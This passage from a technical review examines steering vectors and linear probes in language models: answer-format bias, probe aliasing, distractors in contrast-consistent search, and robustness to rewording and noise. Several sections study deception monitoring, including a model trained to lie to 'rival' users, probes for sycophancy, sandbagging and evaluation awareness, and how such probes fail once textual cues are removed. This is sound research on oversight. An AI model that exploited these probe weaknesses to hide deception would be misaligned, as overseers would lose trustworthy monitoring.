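|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 1.05 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 0.54 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 0.84 |

In the Qwen model, a random perpendicular vector moved the logits about as much as the steering vector did.

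Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the test differently. They divide the further movement by the distance between the logits under v and under a random vector of equal length, and take a ratio below 1 as a sign of equivalence. But v and the random vector are nearly perpendicular, so they are about √2 times their length apart, and even a model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of about 1/√2 = 0.71. The Qwen ratios are 0.67 to 0.73. The Llama ratios are lower, 0.47 to 0.68, mainly because v has a larger effect than a random vector in Llama.

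The other experiments used classifiers to score generated text for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared average scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated the scores as equivalent when d was below 0.2. Adding a random perpendicular vector to v gave a mean d of 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. The added vectors had length 1, so they hardly changed v's direction if v was much longer.

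Some results exceed the threshold. With 50 random directions, the mean Cohen's d was 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a further test on different kinds of prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance would normally make it smaller.

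They also compared the difference in means with the first principal component. The cosine similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet all ten comparisons gave a Cohen's d below 0.26. Such small differences are suspicious because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If both vectors had strong effects, a component with the wrong sign should push the trait the opposite way and produce a large difference. Perhaps neither vector changed the scores much at that strength, in which case almost any two vectors would seem equivalent. A comparison with unsteered text on the same scale would test this explanation.

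A trait score is a single number that many vectors can change by the same amount, so success on that score doesn't show that a vector represents the trait. The experiments don't establish the stronger claim that the vectors can't be distinguished by any output, and the logits suggest that they could be distinguished by many outputs.

### Answer-format bias and changed instructions

Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a vector's effect depends on how the test question is worded. An answer bias remained even after they balanced their training pairs, and they named it *steerability bias*. It mostly favoured "Yes" over "No", while the preference between A and B varied by dataset.

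A model's ordinary tendency to choose a particular option adds a constant to the logit difference, which a researcher can measure and subtract. A difference in steerability between "Yes" and "No" answers can't be removed this way, because steerability is the slope of the logit difference against steering strength. If the slope is 2 when the positive answer is "Yes" and 0.5 when it is "No", subtracting a constant from either line leaves both slopes unchanged.

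Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions around the question. For the belief that no humans are watching, one instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans" and another stated the opposite. They placed these in the system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, or before the user's question. They then computed a vector in one setting and applied it in another. To make the comparison fair, they gave all vectors for a dataset the same length and calculated

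relative steerability = slope with the transferred vector / slope with a vector from the new setting

A value of 1 means that the transfer loses nothing. Across 40 datasets, behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting usually stayed easy to steer after the change. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.891 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.694 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Steering was weaker on average in the new settings, especially for Qwen.

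Vectors transferred better between settings in which the unsteered model behaved similarly, but the relationship was modest. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The difference in behaviour correlated much more strongly with the cosine between the two settings' vectors, at −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. An instruction that changes the model's behaviour therefore reliably changes the vector a researcher would extract, but its effect on how well the old vector works is less predictable.

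Later work supports the finding that steering success depends heavily on the dataset. Braun's seven formats mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, and Braun concludes that better training data can't make steering reliable. This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because all seven formats used the same questions, layer and difference-in-means method. The results don't show what better questions or a different selection of pairs could achieve.

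Agreement between vectors is also an unreliable sign that steering will work. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors built from different cues and datasets. In Gemma-3 12B, where steering changed behaviour, the vectors for three of the four cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, and the fourth was not aligned with them. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering had no effect on behaviour, yet vectors from different datasets still had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64. An unintended difference between the two prompts in each pair could produce this agreement, since it points the same way in every dataset that uses the same format.

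### A fixed vector on reworded prompts

Tan and colleagues added instructions meant to change the model's behaviour. A paraphrase that keeps the task the same is a milder test. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a logical reasoning task in which models judge whether short arguments are valid. Models often make mistakes when a valid argument has an absurd conclusion, such as "Some apples are institutions", or when an invalid one has a sensible conclusion.

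In a training set of 2,400 arguments, the steering vector was the mean activation on those the model had classified correctly minus the mean on those it had classified wrongly. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering raised accuracy on another 2,400 arguments from 58% to 74%. It also reduced the *content effect*, a measure of how much accuracy depends on plausibility and validity, from 44 to 6 percentage points.

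For the paraphrase test, Valentino and colleagues kept this vector and gave each test argument a randomly chosen template. GPT-4.5 wrote the alternative templates, which changed the instruction, the layout of the premises and the words just before the answer, where the researchers added the vector. Steering still worked overall in the Llama model, with similar results for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The best steering strength varied somewhat, so a strength chosen for one template may be less effective with another.

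All the templates still asked for a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", which may have made the test easier. Valentino and colleagues found that negative strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive strengths on invalid ones. The best strength for Llama 3.2 1B was negative, although the vector pointed from wrong judgements towards correct ones. This suggests that steering partly shifted the model between the two verdicts. Such a shift would persist under any paraphrase that kept the same verdicts, whether or not the model reasoned better.

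Changing the task gave less consistent results. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, the vector raised accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% in the Llama model and from 53.6% to 56.4% in the Qwen model, but lowered it from 62.2% to 52.2% in the Gemma model. On a second reasoning task, the vector did not help any of the three models.

A vector's stability under paraphrased test prompts doesn't contradict the large changes that Braun and colleagues found when they reworded the training pairs. For a small push, the effect of steering on a prompt is roughly

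λ (r · v)

where r describes how strongly the later layers respond to each entry of the activation on that prompt. Rewording the training pairs changes v, while rewording the test prompt changes r. Either can change a great deal without affecting the dot product much. Braun's own results include both kinds of change, because the test questions were plain and six of the seven formats had an instruction or examples. Those six vectors worked on prompts that looked quite different from the ones they came from.

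For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) each have an effect of 1 on a prompt with r = (1, 0, 0). If a paraphrase changes r to (0.9, 0.1, 0), the effects are 1.2 and 0.9, so both vectors still work. If another paraphrase changes r to (0.9, −0.4, 0), the second vector's effect is still 0.9, but the first's is −0.3 because its second component, which had no effect on the original prompt, now steers in the wrong direction. A researcher choosing between two vectors that perform equally well on one template has good reason to test both on several others and compare their effects prompt by prompt.

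## When a probe reads something other than the intended property

A direction can measure the wrong property even if it comes from hundreds of pairs, stays stable when the pairs are resampled and classifies new pairs perfectly. This happens when another property changes together with the intended one in every training pair. Both properties then give the training texts the same labels, so training a probe for each produces the same probe twice. Testing on new pairs of the same kind can't reveal the problem.

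### Truth or the prescribed answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this problem *perfect aliasing* and demonstrates it with a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The game prescribes a true answer to an ally and a false one to a rival:

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Do the labels agree? |
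|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

A probe trained only on ally prompts could be reading either the true bit or the prescribed answer. Only rival prompts can distinguish the two, because their labels are exact opposites there. On rival prompts, any probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer therefore add up to 1.

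Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this game until it lied on every rival prompt in the evaluation. The model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed from prompt to prompt, so the letter alone didn't reveal the answer. At the final layer, probes trained on ally prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts across three training runs.

An AUROC of 0.006 is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe that found no information would score about 0.5. When Jayabahu trained probes on ally and rival prompts together, with the true bit as the label, their AUROC on new rival prompts was 1.000. A researcher who believed that the original probes were truth probes might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth when it lied.

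The mixed probes had about 700 training examples and the ally probes only about 350, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. It does show that a linear probe could still recover the true bit, though the model may just have kept a copy of it from the prompt. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. This is evidence against copying, but no model deceived reliably in that version.

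The decomposition of difference vectors shows why mixing helps. Take pairs in which the true bit is 1 in the positive prompt and 0 in the negative one, and let c be the effect of the truth and b the effect of the prescribed answer. For an ally, the difference vector is

c + b + eᵢ

For a rival, the prescribed answer changes in the opposite direction, so the difference vector is

c − b + eᵢ

Averaging equal numbers of both cancels b, just as randomising the answer letters cancels the effect of the letter.

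A probe trained on aliased labels may still read the intended property. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the true bit, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival prompts. The training labels are compatible with both readings, so Jayabahu could not have known from the ally data which one to expect.

### Aliasing in benchmark data

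Researchers often compare texts from different benchmarks, which makes aliasing likely. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abductive reasoning means inferring the best explanation for some observations). The probes reached 100% accuracy, but each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, and the benchmarks differed in number of answer options and response length. When they removed the parts of the activations that could be predicted from source, option count and response length, accuracy fell to chance. They concluded that the probes had relied entirely on format.

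This test doesn't fully support their conclusion, because the source and the kind of reasoning share the same label. Removing everything that predicts the source also removes any linear difference between the kinds of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent that difference. The original 100% accuracy is uninformative for the same reason. Settling the question would require examples of different kinds of reasoning in the same format, and of the same kind in different formats.

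*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* comes closer to that design. Probes for evaluation awareness are usually built by comparing benchmark questions with ordinary requests, but benchmark questions also tend to have a distinctive structure. The study varies context and format separately, giving four combinations like the four rows of the game. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts. This criticism applies less to Heidari and colleagues' 16 matched pairs, because the prompts in each pair had the same style and length.

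### Arbitrary features satisfy the CCS loss

Instead of labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS) requires the probe's answers to the two halves of a pair to be consistent. In 2023, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proved that this requirement doesn't single out truth at all. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has fewer than ten words. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and consider a probe that outputs

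p⁺ = h for the "Yes" half and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" half

The two outputs always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0. Both terms of the CCS loss are therefore at their minimum of zero, even though the probe only measures the length of the question.

The proof shows that such a probe exists as a mathematical function. It doesn't show that a linear probe can compute the function or that training would find it, so the researchers also tested what CCS learns in practice. One experiment used film reviews, each to be classified as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They then trained CCS from 50 random starting points on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

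The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well until "Banana" or "Shed" was added to the text, which reduced their accuracy on the reviews to 50%. Many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Others did not, although the probes differed only in their starting point. The first principal component of the difference vectors also varied with the added word.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers an explanation for this result. A model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana", along their own directions. The difference between the two halves of a pair then depends on the added word, even though both halves end with that word and subtraction might be expected to cancel it.

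Suppose that, along one direction in activation space, the "positive" half minus the "negative" half is 6 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and 2 when it ends in "Shed". CCS normalisation subtracts the average, 4, which leaves +2 for "Banana" and −2 for "Shed". If the true sentiment contributes only +1 or −1 along another direction, the added word produces four times as much variance as the sentiment. The word will then dominate the first principal component, and CCS can easily use it to give the two halves of each pair opposite and confident answers.

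### Opinions as distractors

Real datasets rarely contain anything as artificial as "Banana" and "Shed". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* also ran a more realistic experiment, in which the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The prompt ended with "I think it is" followed by one of the two answers. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

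Even here, it isn't clear what the probes were reading. The prompt repeats a word, such as "positive", when the final answer agrees with Alice, and contains two different words when it disagrees. A probe that detects the repetition would match Alice's opinion perfectly without representing anybody's beliefs, a possibility the paper raises. This is another case of aliasing. A researcher could test it by having Alice call the review "wonderful" or "dreadful", so that agreement no longer requires a repeated word.

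The paper also tested an implicit opinion in a topic-classification task. The examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while the other unsupervised methods still classified most of these texts correctly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* could not reproduce this failure in three other models, where CCS remained accurate. A distractor that misleads a probe in one model may therefore have little effect in another.

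### Normalising within clusters

The explanation for the "Banana" result also suggests a fix. If the difference between the halves is 6 for one group of prompts and 2 for the other, subtracting each group's own average leaves zero in both. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* does this without group labels. The method averages the two activations of each pair, clusters these averages with a standard algorithm, and normalises each cluster separately. The difference between the two answers cancels in the pair average, so the clusters should reflect features that both halves share, such as the added word.

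The table shows mean accuracy on film reviews for Mistral-7B. Logistic regression, which uses the correct labels, roughly shows what a linear probe can achieve.

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Normalisation within clusters | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random word | First principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
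| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Clustering helped greatly in three of the four cases but still fell short of the labelled probe. It needs a mixture of true answers within every cluster, whereas ordinary CCS normalisation needs one only across the whole dataset. Normalising a cluster of only positive reviews would remove the truth signal along with the distractor. This is a risk for film reviews because both halves of a pair contain the same review, so their average may well reflect its sentiment. The gains suggest that this didn't happen often in these experiments, but a researcher without labels couldn't check.

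Clustering did not help when the prompt changed how well the unsupervised methods worked. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain question and 0.76 when the prompt introduced a careful professor. With clustering, the scores were 0.65 and 0.76. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with both prompts, so truth was about equally accessible to a labelled probe, and the professor prompt apparently just made it easier for CCS to find.

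In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested the clustering repair on a more natural distractor. They gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two at random. Clustering didn't appreciably improve either CCS or the first principal component.

### Which distractors capture a probe

Canavan and colleagues added three distractors to the maths problems. The professor's endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different grammatical tense changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that a feature lowers accuracy more when it is more *salient*, meaning more prominent in the model's activations.

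Other tests used datasets that already contained competing properties. In a collection of political statements, the prompt was about factual correctness, but nearly all the methods gave answers that matched a statement's political leaning better than its correctness. In a collection of online comments, most methods gave answers that matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness. Some of these methods used labels from an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, but this didn't reliably prevent the problem. Combining the votes of many principal components did help with the political statements.

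Salience is a plausible explanation, but these experiments mostly infer it from the failures it is meant to explain. An 8-billion-parameter model's activations may also encode the political leaning of an obscure claim clearly but contain little information about whether the claim is correct. A better test would use labels to measure how much the activations vary with each property, then predict from those measurements which property an unsupervised method will detect.

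### The polarity study and its nonsense word

A probe for truth should change its answer when a statement changes to its opposite. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested for this in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and trained CCS on the activations of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters.

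Each pair gives four probabilities. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ the outputs for the harmful one. *Polar consistency* is

PC = ½ [(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so the squared differences should be small. The signs make PC negative if the probe prefers the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. The *contradiction index* is

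CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Here are three of the study's invented examples, along with a probe that always outputs 0.5:

| Probe | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
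| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

A PC near zero can mean that a probe is consistent or that it has no information, so PC is useful only together with accuracy and CI. In the larger models, the median CI was 0.41 at layers where the probe was at least 75% accurate. This is closer to the uninformative probe's 0.50 than to the good example's 0.17. Neither PC nor CI can distinguish a probe that accepts safe statements from one that accepts harmful ones. Safe statements also tend to be kinder than harmful ones, so a probe for pleasantness could score well on both measures.

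Sadiekh and colleagues tested whether the probes respond to negation. In one dataset of 1,250 statements, the two statements in each pair differed by the word "not". The word appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so its presence alone could identify the class with only about 53% accuracy. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. Replacing the negated pairs with a mixture of negated and reworded ones changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the measures reflect meaning rather than surface patterns.

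The drop is weaker evidence than this suggests. A sentence with "ttt" no longer states the opposite of its partner, so the labels "harmful" and "safe" no longer describe a difference in meaning. Almost any probe that used "not" should do worse, including one that had learned word combinations such as "not" followed by an insult. The strange token could also disturb the activations for reasons unrelated to negation. The small change with the mixed pairs is better evidence against the probe depending on the single word "not".

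Finding no drop in accuracy is more informative if the probe was accurate to begin with. It would then mean that the probe could separate the statements without a real negation, perhaps because the model treated "ttt" as a negation or because some other cue revealed the answer. A probe that started near chance had little accuracy to lose, which probably explains why the small models' scores changed little. Only 1.6% of their layers reached 75% accuracy on the meaningful datasets, compared with 28% in the larger models.

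A more informative control would replace "not" once with another negation, such as "by no means", and once with an ordinary word that leaves the claim unchanged, such as "really". A probe that responds to meaning should stay accurate with the other negation and fall to chance with the ordinary word. Both replacements are normal English, so unfamiliar text couldn't explain the result.

### Removing the words that give the answer away

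The lexical floor measures how well word counts alone can classify the pairs. A complementary test removes text that reveals the property and checks how well the probe still works. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did this with probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Filtering out tokens that gave explicit evidence of the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asked for it or written reasoning that mentioned it, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

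The probes also did worse on models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. The AUROC for bias was 0.58 in these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and for sandbagging it was 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.89. The extra training may have altered how the model represents the behaviour, which could explain some of the drop. The filtering test doesn't have this problem because it changes only the text. Together, the two tests make it likely that much of the original performance came from written evidence, which a person or a text classifier could have found without a probe.

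*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. A score so far below chance means the probe ranked harmless requests above malicious ones almost every time, though the paper describes the drop as a collapse. Perhaps deleting the suspicious words made the malicious requests look more innocent than the harmless ones. The probe clearly depended heavily on those words, but the remaining activations may still contain information about intent.

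Using the same vocabulary in malicious and harmless requests avoids the side effects of deletion. The same paper found weaknesses in ordinary probes on such pairs, and training probes on contrasting pairs substantially improved the results in a small pilot.

### Rewording the test statements

Researchers can also keep the property fixed and change the style of the text. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite this material in four registers: a textbook, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet language. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, then tested how well the probes classified answers to the other 100 in all four registers.

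In four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC on new textbook questions was 0.775. The table shows how the average changed when the test data differed from the training data in other ways.

| Test data | Mean change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | −0.03 |
| Other registers | −0.095 |
| MMLU-medical, another exam collection | −0.12 |
| MedMCQA, an Indian entrance exam collection | −0.21 |

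Clinical notes, with their fragments and abbreviations, were the hardest register for all four models. Training on the same number of questions from a mixture of registers avoided much of the original loss. It raised AUROC by an average of 0.061 in the three non-textbook registers and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook questions.

The larger loss on MedMCQA is harder to explain. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in the style of the training questions, AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559, so format can't be the main cause. The losses from specialty and register are too small to add up to 0.21. They suspect the loss comes from how the exam's wrong answers were written. For example, a probe might learn that one exam's wrong answers sound less plausible, which would not help on an exam with more plausible wrong answers. They didn't test this directly.

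Changing the register also affected the probe's best threshold more than its ranking of the answers. In one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across registers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore make many more errors than the modest drop in AUROC suggests.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made true and false statements look unfamiliar while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged the clauses in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They also negated statements and reversed their labels. They measured unfamiliarity by *perplexity*, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to a text's tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among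 20 equally likely tokens.

Across ten models and four datasets, probes generally became worse at separating true from false statements as perplexity rose. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual statements, AUROC started at 0.96 or more and fell with both linear and nonlinear probes. Translation was an exception, reducing AUROC considerably without raising perplexity. Negation left the nonlinear probe's AUROC almost unchanged.

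Haller and colleagues both trained and tested their probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance can't simply mean that a probe had learned the wrong style. They interpret it as a sign that the model's own representation of truth is fragile. But a typo in a city's name can make it unclear which city the statement is about, and a translation can introduce mistakes. In those cases the model may have nothing reliable to represent. Mishra and colleagues' rewritten clinical notes and casual questions had six to seven times the perplexity of the originals but caused only a moderate loss in probe performance, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine the size of the loss.

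### When the model's representation has changed

A probe that read the intended property in the original text can still fail on new text. The new wording may change the model's activations so that the property lies along another direction or is no longer linearly readable. In that case, the failure reflects how the model represents the property and isn't evidence that the probe read something else in the original text.

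*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this reply. The researchers asked models to judge factual statements under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 97% of the time under neutral instructions and 10% under deceptive ones. The researchers then broke the activations down into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using only a few features. The average features under honest and deceptive instructions differed sharply from around layers 10 to 15, while those under honest and neutral instructions stayed similar.

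However, they averaged over true and false statements together. An instruction to be dishonest could shift all the activations by the same amount without changing the difference between activations on true and false statements. This would change the threshold a probe needs but not its AUROC.

Their probes don't resolve the question either. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the answer the model had been told to give. Under the deceptive instruction, this answer is the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of an accurate probe turns it into an equally accurate truth probe. Applying the probe trained under the honest instruction, unchanged, to the deceptive condition would show whether it predicts the truth or the instructed answer.

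Jayabahu ran this kind of comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and 14 variants of the system prompt. Probes retrained on each variant's ally prompts had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 for the truth on rival prompts. A single frozen probe from a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants. In the most extreme case, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally prompts. The truth was still readable along the frozen probe's direction, so the low score came from a change in what the retrained probe measured, not from the instructions reversing the model's representation of truth.

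Freezing a probe can work worse than retraining it. When Jayabahu froze mixed probes from the game with a stated bit and applied them to the version where the model had to infer the bit, AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes retrained on the new task reached 1.000, so the information was available but the old direction didn't capture it.

Separating a misdirected probe from a changed representation therefore takes an additional test on the original kind of text. The researcher writes cases in the familiar wording in which the intended property and the suspected alternative disagree. The results of three tests point to different explanations:

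| Frozen probe, original wording, properties disagree | Frozen probe, new wording | Retrained probe, new wording | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Works | The original probe read another property |
| Works | Fails | Works | The model represents the property along a different direction |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The property is no longer linearly readable, or there are too few examples |

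The retrained probe also needs test cases in which the properties disagree. Otherwise its success could come from the same aliasing, as Jayabahu's retrained probes show. Training one probe on both wordings doesn't replace these tests, because if the two wordings use different directions, a probe that adds those directions can work on both. Mishra and colleagues' improvement from mixed registers could have come from such a combination or from a common direction that textbook questions alone didn't reveal.

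The model's own answers provide a further check. If the model still judges reworded statements correctly when the probe fails, it has kept the relevant information in some form. In two of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested, the AUROC of the model's own "Yes" or "No" judgement fell by an average of 0.063 outside the textbook register. This suggests that part of the probes' drop in performance came from the models themselves performing worse on the reworded questions, and no choice of training pairs would fix that part.

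## Noise added to the activations

A researcher can test a linear probe's sensitivity by adding random numbers to the activations instead of rewording the prompt. The size of this disturbance is known, and a short calculation gives its effect on a trained probe. Rewording changes the activations in ways that are hard to predict, and it may also change the property that the probe should read.

### What random noise does to a linear probe

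Suppose a researcher adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each entry of an activation. If ε is the noise vector, the probe's score changes by w · ε. This change is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖.

Let m be the activation's signed distance from the probe's boundary, which is positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side:

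m = ±(w · h + t) / ‖w‖

The sign in front is plus for a positive text and minus for a negative one, and t sets the threshold. The probe classifies the noisy activation correctly with probability

Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

In the example from the start of the report, the probe with w = (2, 0, −1) scored the betrayal sentence 2.5 and the greeting sentence −2.5. Since w has length √5, both activations are m = 2.5/√5 = 1.12 from the boundary. With σ = 1, each has a probability of Φ(1.12) = 0.87 of staying on the correct side. Accuracy falls to 0.6 when σ is about 4 times m (m/σ = 0.253), which is 4.4 here.

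*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the same relation to calculate how close a linear image classifier's nearest error must be, given its error rate in noise. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, d, but the length of the noise vector depends on it and is about σ√d. In 2,048 dimensions, noise that reduces accuracy to 0.6 (σ ≈ 4m) therefore has a length of about 4m × 45 = 180m, which is 180 times the length of the shortest push that would change the answer.

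Only the noise's component along w affects the probe's score, and on average that component accounts for 1/2,048 of the noise's squared length. A probe that tolerates a lot of random noise may therefore still be sensitive to a disturbance along w, such as a change in style that the probe has learned to use.

Real test activations lie at different distances from the boundary, so accuracy under noise is the average of Φ(mᵢ/σ). When σ is much larger than the distances, this is approximately

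0.5 + 0.4 m̄/σ

where m̄ is the mean signed distance. Setting it to 0.6 gives σ ≈ 4m̄. Accuracy without noise counts how many distances are positive, while the noise needed to reduce accuracy to 0.6 roughly measures their average. Two probes can therefore have the same accuracy and very different tolerances for noise.

This measure isn't especially sensitive to examples near the boundary. For example, one probe might have four test activations at distance 1 from the boundary, and another might have two at 0.2 and two at 1.8. At σ = 0.2, the first probe still has an accuracy of 1.00 and the second has dropped to 0.92, but both fall to 0.6 at a σ just under 4. Accuracy under small amounts of noise is more useful to a researcher who cares about borderline cases.

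### Does critical noise measure redundancy?

*Critical noise* is the smallest σ at which a probe's accuracy falls below a set threshold, here 0.6. Reblitz-Richardson proposes it as a measure that keeps changing after accuracy has levelled off, and argues that it reflects both the margin between the classes and the redundancy of the representation. A representation is redundant if it encodes a property in many directions, so that noise that destroys one leaves the others intact.

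Redundancy has no separate effect in the noise formula. Suppose a property shifts 16 entries of the activation by +1 in positive texts and by −1 in negative ones. If a probe weights these entries equally, the activations lie √16 = 4 from its boundary. If the property instead shifts a single entry by +4 or −4, the distance is still 4, and everything else in the formula is also the same. A rotation of the activation space turns one case into the other, and noise that is equally strong in all directions has the same effect in both.

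If a probe reads only one of the 16 entries, its distance is 1 and its critical noise is a quarter as large, even though the representation is just as redundant. Redundancy raises critical noise only when the probe uses it to increase the margin.

Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the measure doesn't separate the two cases, but setting individual entries to zero would. Zeroing one of the 16 entries reduces the equal-weight probe's distance from 4 to 3.75, whereas zeroing the single entry in the second case reduces the distance to 0.

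### Critical noise over the course of training

Reblitz-Richardson measured critical noise at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps from the untrained model to step 36,000. Using the pairs of moral and neutral sentences described earlier, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on clean activations at each of the 16 layers, then kept it fixed and added noise to the test activations at σ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The critical noise was the smallest of these values at which accuracy, averaged over ten draws of noise, fell below 0.6. A layer whose accuracy never fell below 0.6 was assigned a critical noise of 100.

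Each reading is coarse, because a value of 10 only means that accuracy crossed 0.6 somewhere between 3 and 10. Repeated draws are also necessary, because with 96 test texts, accuracy in a single draw has a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, half the distance between the threshold and chance. Averaging ten draws reduces this to 1.6 points.

| Training step | Mean accuracy | Mean critical noise | Early layers | Late layers |
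|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
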